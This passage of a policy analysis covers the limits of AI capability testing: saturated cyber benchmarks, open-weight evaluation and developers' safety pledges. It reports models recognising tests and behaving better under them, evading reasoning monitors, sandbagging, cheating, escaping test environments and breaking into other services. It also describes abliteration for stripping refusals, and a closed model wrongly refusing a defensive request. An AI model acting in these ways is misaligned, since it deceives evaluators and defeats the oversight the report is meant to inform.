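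Other tests have lasted no longer. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. It also reported 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, on which frontier models had scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend a good deal on the set-up. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but only 70.3 per cent with its standard one.

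Saturation can affect one part of a test and not another. In Irregular's cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent. Nobody can tell from those scores whether the new model is slightly or vastly better, because it could not have scored higher. On evasion, or avoiding detection, there was still room to measure an improvement, but the two models scored almost the same, at 52 and 51 per cent.

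Evaluators can sometimes make an old test hard again quickly. When OpenAI ran a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 100 per cent to 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a harder test, ExploitGym, it scored 42.4 per cent. The newer flaws in the rebuilt test may be more difficult, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, people keep discovering software flaws, so evaluators have a steady supply of new questions. A biology test would be much harder to refresh this way.

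AI models completed the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hardest cyber tests in under eight months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that Ball and Frazier cited, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. AISI then built a series of harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the hardest of these, Zero Energy, to last "for a lot longer" than it did.

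### A test that cost $168 a run

Zero Energy is also the best evidence that testing can keep up, because it was so cheap to run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute modelled the likely threats to a company network and put the security design through a review, rather than planting a weakness for the model to find, as evaluators do in many hacking tests.

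GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). These successes showed that the network could be breached even though it had no planted weakness. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no way in.

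The AI Security Institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. If that was typical, the 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in total, compared with $810,000 to time people on 27-hour tasks in the example above. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Nobody had to time a person first, because a break-in is a clear success even if nobody knows how long a human hacker would need.

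Twelve successes in 12 runs also supported a fairly firm conclusion, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving that. To rule out a rare ability with similar confidence, an evaluator may need to see the model fail thousands of times.

The models had an easier job than most attackers would, because they faced no defenders and started with extra access. A real company might have staff who would notice an intruder within five hours, and the public versions of the models have the safeguards that AISI's versions lacked. Still, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

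The $168 also leaves out the cost of building the network, which took specialist staff and the NCSC's help. Now that two models break in every time, AISI can't use simple success rates to tell whether the next model is better. It could get more use out of the network by correcting the set-up error, adding defenders, or comparing how quickly and cheaply models succeed. Those changes would also take work, though probably less than starting again.

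A saturated test can still warn of danger. OpenAI's safety framework classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level of capability for Astra, a conclusion that did not require a precise measurement. The rule for handling such uncertainty can matter as much as the speed of testing. A late or saturated test leads to more caution if a developer or government adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, but to a release if it waits for proof. The first approach also gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

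### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a smaller problem for Zero Energy than for most tests, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a network. It is a much bigger problem for tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do when it could behave badly. METR wrote in its winter report that AI systems are typically aware of being tested, can choose to behave better when they are, and "in fact do so".

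Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of certain real situations, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 2 per cent of the time. If the next version has the same tendencies but detects 95 per cent of tests, they will see it misbehave only 0.5 per cent of the time. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had fallen by three-quarters, even though the only change was that the model detected more tests.

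The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, described more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

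That second finding is a problem because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model that changes its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested. METR is exploring this method along with several others. It may build simulations realistic enough to pass for real work, though it doesn't know whether this is feasible. It is also looking at probes that search a model's internal activity for signs that it is thinking about a test. Finally, it may study how companies could track and investigate bad behaviour in real use, where the problem doesn't arise in the same way. This would only find bad behaviour after the model was already in use inside or outside the company.

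A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch sandbagging and cheating. It has found many cases of cheating, but after testing OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging.

### What even a good test leaves open

Some limits would remain even if evaluators had unlimited money. In December 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They said evaluations also can't reliably forecast what later models will do or robustly assess the risks from AI that acts autonomously. They concluded that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way to keep AI safe.

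They were writing about much weaker models, but their first distinction still applies. AISI's Zero Energy result is a lower bound. Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets covers only the targets Irregular tried, though readers could easily mistake it for an upper bound.

METR's work on GPT-5 shows how an evaluator can partly make up for this. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Both made METR more confident that it had measured the model's real abilities, but neither is a test in the ordinary sense. The checklist depends on the developer knowing the answers and giving them honestly, and the review depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger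 models would take considerable further work.

Lyons's objection to certifying language models is a broader version of the same point. A lower bound is enough for the kind of warning Ball and Frazier want, but not for a certificate of safety.

### The cost of containing models under test

In summer 2026, models under test reached other companies' systems and dealt with real people, so evaluators now also have to pay for containment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) called the incident "one of several across the sector" and reported that AISI could resume most testing that week.

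Besides adding network controls and monitoring, AISI had promised to rethink how it designed tests and their environments before it restarted the riskiest tests. Several of its teams worked on this with the NCSC, and more work remains. All of that effort went into making tests safer rather than harder or more numerous. At METR's November rate, horizons grow by about a third in six weeks, so an evaluator that pauses for that long also has to catch up when it restarts.

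Containment also makes tests less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access because an attacker would have it. An agent without access may fail at a task it could complete in the real world, for example because it can't look up a manual or download a tool. It may also guess more easily that it is being tested, since few real jobs happen on a sealed network. Evaluators can build a convincing imitation of the internet inside the test, but building it and keeping it up to date adds work. The $168 run used a closed, simulated network that somebody had already paid for.

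A small evaluator may find these demands harder to meet than AISI did, which had a large technical staff and could call on a national cyber agency. A nonprofit with a dozen people and a few days' access to a model may have to either skip the most dangerous tests or run them with weaker controls.

### Whether AI can build the tests

Testing might keep pace with AI models if the models could help build the tests. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. None of the designs was useful, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed by Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised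 that the models did poorly on them.

These results fit Epoch AI's warning about where progress has been fastest. Deciding what a test should measure takes judgement, and no computer can mark the answer. But evaluators spend much of their time on other work, such as writing code, setting up simulated networks and reading records of what agents did, and models do a lot of that well.

Suppose a new set of tests takes a year, with three months for design, six for building and three for timing people. If AI makes the building ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls to about six and a half months. Horizons would grow about three and a half times in that period, instead of tenfold in a year. Even if the building took no time, the evaluator would still need six months for design and timing. To go faster, it would have to automate the design as well, or use tests like Zero Energy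 that don't depend on timing people.

AI seems to be helping developers a great deal too. METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, using an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the investigation, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be helping the company's researchers to produce that speed-up. A model's capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods had to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour alone yields a less than proportional gain. In Cotra's simple model, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to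 about ten because the easiest ideas are found first.

That estimate rests on rough assumptions, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar boost of about 12 times. METR redacted most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI. No comparable estimate exists for evaluators. If AI helps them less than it helps developers, testing will fall further behind even as it gets faster.

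Outside evaluators may also have weaker AI to work with than developers do. METR's Progress Report describes another experiment, in which agents were given a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one while another model watched for it. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent's. A developer can use its best unreleased model to monitor another of similar strength. An outside evaluator that can use only models already on sale may have to monitor a stronger model with a weaker one, unless the developer gives it access to a stronger one.

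Evaluators would also need a reason to trust a test that a model wrote. A model that can recognise a test may be able to write one with gaps that favour the model being tested, especially if that is itself or a closely related model. METR has started to measure how well AI systems can reason about tampering with evaluations. For now, evaluators can reduce the risk by having a different developer's model write the test and people check it, though the checking takes up some of the time the model saved.

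## Whether to improve the tests for open-weight models or exempt them

Evaluators can test a closed model in roughly the form its customers will use, but for an open-weight model they have to work out what other people could turn it into. Burak Oktenli, who defended the White House's exemption, thinks this makes a federal test obsolete within days of release. But a developer can't take back published weights, so even a poor test of an open-weight model might be worth more than a good test of a closed one. Whether to improve the tests or drop them depends on how much a flawed test would find and whether holding a model back would still prevent much harm.

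### What a test of open weights has to cover

Removing refusals is the easiest change a user can make. One common method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, notes that removing safeguards can take minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. An evaluator would also have to check whether the answer was correct, because removing refusals does not add to a model's knowledge.

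Fine-tuning can add to what an open-weight model knows. If a developer leaves hacking data out of a model's training, a user can train the model on some later. Evaluators therefore have to guess how much data, skill and computing power an attacker would use, then use about as much themselves. OpenAI did a version of this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them to be as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that they still fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework.

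Tools are a problem for closed models too, but a closed model's developer can retest it when somebody builds a better tool, and restrict the model if necessary. Evaluators of open-weight models have to anticipate the tools of the next year or two.

Open-weight models are easier to test in one respect. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer needs control over access to monitor users, ban them or screen their requests. An attacker who runs the weights privately faces none of these defences, so evaluators don't have to spend days measuring how well they work and can concentrate on what the model is able to do.

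### How evaluators have approximated it

CAISI's most detailed published test of an open-weight model is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which came out three weeks after the weights. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers rather than using Z.ai's service, because a hosted version might behave differently. It used a compressed version of the weights, as Z.ai seems to, and reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that compression had not seriously degraded the model's performance.

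The results on safeguards depended heavily on how CAISI phrased the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. SaferAI, a nonprofit, reported no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

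CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. This probably matters little for hacking, since the model was already cooperating with the exploit tasks. It matters more for biology, because CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. The results therefore don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon if its refusals were removed.

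Evaluators had a rare chance to test an open-weight model, Kimi K3, before its weights came out. Moonshot AI offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the two governments' institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did about 20 times.

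Moonshot published the weights on schedule, so the public had four days' warning. The institutes had access early enough to affect the release, but they had to leave out some tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2 but got them too late to affect that model's release.

Later tests show how much can be discovered after a release. On 30 October Japan's AI safety institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, the next version, whose ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers had the model work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and that it produced working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A general hacking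 test might not have revealed this, because somebody first had to think of using the published fixes. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions.

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have also served to promote American AI. When the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" in a statement published by NIST. The later reports contain careful measurements that businesses can use, but comparing leading American and Chinese models does not establish whether a developer should publish a particular set of weights.

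### What a flawed test is worth

A simple formula shows what the decision turns on. The value of testing a model before release is roughly

value = *p* × *d* × *a* × *u* × *H* − *C*

where

- *p* is the chance that the model has a dangerous capability
- *d* is the chance that the test detects it
- *a* is the chance that the developer then acts
- *u* is the share of the harm that only action before release can avert
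- *H* is the harm the capability would otherwise do
- *C* is the cost of the delay.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. In this example, the open model is harder to test and its developer can do nothing after release, while the developer of the closed model can still prevent 70 per cent of the harm by adding filters or withdrawing the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
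| *p* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *d* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *u* | 0.3 | 1 |
| Value before costs | 0.0072*H* | 0.016*H* |

On these figures, the worse test is worth more than twice as much as the better one. It remains worth more unless *d* falls below 0.18, meaning it misses more than four in five dangerous capabilities, or *u* falls below 0.45.

Either test can still cost more than it is worth. If a month's delay costs $100 million in lost business and lost use, the open test is worth running when the harm at stake exceeds about $6 billion, and the closed test when it exceeds about $14 billion. A weak model that could do only modest damage would fall below these thresholds, which is a good reason to exempt small open models, whether or not large ones should be exempt too.

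Oktenli's argument about thousands of variants is mainly a claim about *d*. But evaluators don't need to test every variant, only to build one or two that are about as dangerous as a determined attacker could make them, since most of the others will be less dangerous. For hacking, they may hardly need to modify the recent Chinese models, which already comply with hacking requests. An evaluator with the weights might then do as well as with a closed model, and a *d* of 0.6 would raise the open test's value to 0.024*H*. In biology, where fine-tuning could add specialised knowledge and checking an answer may require a laboratory, *d* could be far lower.

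Oktenli also worries that people would trust a model more because the government had tested it, which the formula leaves out. In the example, 3 per cent of tests miss a dangerous capability (0.05 × 0.6). False confidence would have to increase the harm in those cases by more than half to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for deliberate attacks, since criminals don't wait for government approval. It is more plausible for businesses that might carelessly connect a "tested" model to their systems, and officials could reduce that risk by barring companies from advertising the result.

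The formula has a subtler flaw. It makes tests most valuable when *p* is close to 1, but a government already sure of a danger could act without testing. In December 2026 officials were close to sure about hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that the abilities of the best closed models would probably reach open-weight models in 2027.

### How far open models trail closed ones

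Whether that forecast is right, and how much time it gives defenders, depends on the gap between the best open and closed models. In July, AISI estimated the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The gap tends to be smaller on measures of general capability. Epoch AI reported in May that it had averaged four months since January.

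*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before 3 December a closed model on public sale had first matched each leading open model's score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but by this measure every open model falls another day behind each day until a better one replaces it.

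The type of test also affects the estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on questions kept private and four to six months behind on public ones, which developers can train for. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai had placed it above that model in coding. Private tests are the better guide for decisions about dangerous capabilities, so the three-month figure probably exaggerates how close open models are.

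Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June that fighting over access to Anthropic's Mythos models was pointless when open ones were catching up so quickly. His argument was premature, as the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's exploit test that summer, while Mythos Preview scored 57. By December the argument looked much better, because UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

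*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easier of two networks in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and the networks had no active defenders. But Kimi refused nothing, AISI did not have to modify it, and each success cost about $42. Neither model got into Zero Energy, the hardest network, which OpenAI's two Astra models had broken into.

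AISI concluded that the gap between closed and open models had "broadly held". If so, testing a closed model also gives early warning about open ones. Hospitals that read in April what Mythos Preview could do had until roughly the autumn to prepare for attackers with similar tools. This weakens the argument for testing open models purely to warn defenders, because tests of closed models will already have given them most of that warning. Testing open models would still show defenders exactly when the capability had arrived, and whether an open model could do something that no closed model had done first. AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether later open models will keep up with the spring's large jumps.

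### When holding a model back would help

The gap that matters for *u* is the difference in capability between the new model and the open models already available. If one of those is equally capable, an attacker can download it instead, so holding the new model back achieves little.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a new hacking skill would do its harm evenly over 12 months, until defenders caught up. If an equally capable open model appears *m* months after the first, holding back the first averts *m*/12 of the harm. For *u* to stay above 0.45, the first model needs a lead of about five and a half months. This comparison slightly favors closed models, because open rivals catch up with them too. If an open rival arrives five and a half months after a closed model, which is the middle of AISI's range, *u* for the closed model drops from 0.3 to about 0.14. The open model then needs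 a lead of only about two and a half months for its test to be worth as much as the closed model's.

No American open-weight model seems to have even that. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was about three months behind Kimi when Amazon released it on 1 December. If the White House had reviewed Ergo and persuaded Amazon to wait, anyone could still have downloaded a stronger Chinese model. With *u* at 0.1, the open test in the example is worth 0.0016*H*, less than a quarter as much as the closed test.

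This is the best argument for the exemption as it stands, and it has little to do with whether tests of open weights work. But it depends on the current ranking and on an index of general capability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. An American open model could be the first to give real help with biological weapons while trailing in everything else, and nobody would know without a test.

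Officials told WIRED in August that they would consider covering open models at about the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now reached the level of Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. A fixed threshold at that level would make American companies wait for review of abilities already available in a model that anyone can download from Moonshot. It would be better to require review when a new model is likely to exceed the strongest available open-weight model in some dangerous field. Few models would meet that condition, and they would be the ones for which *u* is highest.

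That trigger would pick out mostly Chinese models, and for these the main limit on the test's value is *a*. Moonshot has no obvious reason to delay a release because an American agency dislikes the results. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it would, the test is worth 0.001*H*, and even a test that never missed a danger would be worth only 0.0025*H*.

### Making market access depend on the review

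MacCarthy's proposal is an attempt to raise *a*. He wants the United States to require every model, open or closed, American or foreign, to pass a safety assessment before it enters the US market. He thinks developers should have the same duty to reduce risks whether or not they publish a model's weights. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that broke into another company's service during a test. MacCarthy sees no reason to drop the tests just because Meta planned to distribute the new model differently.

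Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes the same proposal and adds that China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires developers, including American ones, to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public there. The administration checks that the model follows the government's content rules. Regulators could also withdraw permission later if they found a flaw. The article argues that testing by a neutral international agency, whose results all governments would accept, would be better, and proposes inviting China to help set up the agency.

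The usual objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, who writes about AI, as saying that once a developer publishes weights, people share them "globally in minutes". An American ban would then stop law-abiding companies and researchers from using the model, while attackers abroad would download it anyway.

MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument against gun control, and that governments ban many things that only criminals will continue to do. He also thinks the weights are harder to get than Peng suggests. Most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to download a model, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and all of these are subject to American law. He proposes cooperating with China to deal with offshore companies and customers, and notes that the two countries already work together against online scam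 centres and child abuse networks. He thinks the exemption gives away a bargaining chip.

His point about cloud companies is stronger than his comparison with guns. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of the largest consumer graphics cards. A lone criminal would have to rent the hardware, and a cloud company could refuse. But refusal would only delay the criminal, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for home computers catch up with the best models within a year. Refusal would also do little against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

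Enforcement matters less for preventing accidents. A company that wants an AI agent to manage its email has no reason to break the law to get one, so nearly all such users would comply with a ban. MacCarthy is particularly concerned with the risks of ordinary use, and cites the reported escape of Kimi K3 from a test environment. His proposal could work well against that kind of harm even if every hacker ignored it.

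To prevent deliberate attacks, the ban has to change what the developer does everywhere. If Moonshot failed the review, gave up its American customers and published the weights in Singapore, American hackers could still find a copy. In the worked example, with *u* at 1, the open test would match the closed one only if the threat of losing the American market made a Chinese developer hold back or fix a dangerous model at least 36 per cent of the time. Moonshot has American revenue to lose because it sells access to hosted versions of its models, but nobody knows whether that is enough to have this effect.

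The proposal also needs a pass mark. Since anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, a strict assessment would have to fail every open model above some level of capability. This would amount to a cap on open models, which would hurt defenders too. Just Security reports that when an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model misidentified the request as hacking and refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which worked. GLM-5.2 had never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, and a strict review might have kept it off the market.

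### Middle courses

Developers could run the tests themselves to a public standard. Moonshot partly did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, finds Moonshot unusually frank about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were public.

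AISI's December tests suggest that the reduction did not go far enough. They don't show that it failed, because Moonshot measured exploit-writing, while AISI measured attacks on whole networks, which also take planning and persistence. AISI also had no version of the model without the reduction for comparison. A public standard could fix both problems by specifying which tests developers should run, how much fine-tuning they should attempt and what they should publish.

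Self-testing is usually a weak check, but open weights make it somewhat stronger because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests a week after release and expose a developer that exaggerated. A closed developer faces no such risk unless it gives evaluators access. However, this exposure comes after the weights are already public, so it can only discourage future false claims.

Staged release deals with that problem more directly. A developer first offers the model through its own service, as if it were closed, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did this with both Kimi models, waiting about 11 or 12 days to publish the weights. Z.ai went further by delaying the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed weights for that reason before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3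 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

In the formula, a staged release keeps *u* high and makes *C* much smaller, because customers can use the model while evaluators work. *C* is not zero, because people who need to download the model still have to wait, including companies with confidential data and researchers who study a model's internals. The developer also loses 30 days of a lead that may last only three months.

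The first stage is useful only if evaluators can do what attackers will do later. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 through a hosted version could not run every test they wanted, and a hosted version doesn't normally let anyone remove refusals by editing the weights. Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. So the developer would need to lend evaluators the weights on secure machines or have its own staff make the modifications they asked for. A Chinese company might refuse to give an American agency its weights days before publication, but it would have less to fear than a closed developer because it was about to release them to everyone.

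Regulators could instead test hosted deployments, the versions that cloud companies and other businesses offer to customers. This fits Oktenli's preference for testing complete systems. A hosted open-weight model is much like a closed one because the host can filter requests, keep logs and cut off users. American law can also apply to the host wherever the developer is based.

Tests of hosted models would miss anyone who runs a model privately. CAISI avoided the hosted versions of GLM-5.2 because it wanted to know what the bare weights would do. Testing hosted models would therefore protect ordinary users from accidents and block casual misuse, but only a test before the weights are released could keep a new capability from a capable attacker. A government that can run only a few tests before release would do best to save them for open models that would be more capable than any already available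 to download.

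## Whether developers keep voluntary commitments under competition

Voluntary testing of both open and closed models depends on developers keeping their promises even when a competitor is about to launch. They have kept some promises better than others, in large part because some are more burdensome to keep.

### Why a developer might skip tests it believes in

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers have similar models ready and will share $10 billion of sales. If they launch together, each gets $5 billion. If one spends a month on thorough testing and the other doesn't, the one that skips testing launches first and gets $7 billion, while the other gets $3 billion. Each untested release also costs each developer an expected $1.5 billion, because a serious accident would damage trust in the whole industry and might bring harsh regulation.

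| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A $5 billion, B $5 billion | A $1.5 billion, B $5.5 billion |
| A skips testing | A $5.5 billion, B $1.5 billion | A $2 billion, B $2 billion |

Both developers would rather both test (top left) than both skip the tests (bottom right). But whatever B does, A earns $500 million more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn $2 billion each, even if neither is reckless. Skipping gains a developer $2 billion in sales and costs it $1.5 billion. It also costs the rival $1.5 billion, which the developer can ignore.

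In this example, any penalty above $500 million for skipping would make testing the better choice. Recruits might avoid a careless company, business customers may prefer a well-tested model, and victims may sue. Amodei asks people who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This is his own account, and this pressure works best for practices that outsiders can see. On lawsuits, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, mention new ones against AI companies over loss of control.

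Fear of the government may be the strongest of these pressures. Industry executives thought it risky to bypass the White House's review, and they had seen two Anthropic models go off the market in June. A binding rule, like those proposed in the compulsory testing bills, would go further because neither developer would have to trust the other.

The two developers will also compete again with their next models. Suppose each tests for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips. A developer that skips gains $0.5 billion now and loses $3 billion in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it does better by testing when

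0.5 ≤ 3*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/7.

That is a low bar, so cooperation should be easy if each company can see whether the other really tested and expects later rounds. But developers don't publish how long their evaluators had to test, and a company may expect no later rounds because it thinks the first developer whose AI can improve itself will stay ahead permanently.

### Promises to publish and promises to stop

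At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. They have mostly kept the first part of that promise. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

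Promises to stop have not lasted as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows each company's overall result, its grade for safety frameworks, and whether it answered the survey.

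| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. These four companies received the highest grades, and most of the others had no full framework.

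The grades should be read with some caution. The four companies that ignored the survey came last, so the index partly measures willingness to disclose. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. These objections matter less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

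A developer can also keep its rule and interpret it generously. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases collected by a watchdog group, the Midas Project:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. Critics argued that its framework then required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure.
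- Google released a much stronger version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode the same month and at first cited evaluations of an older model. It later said it had done additional ones.
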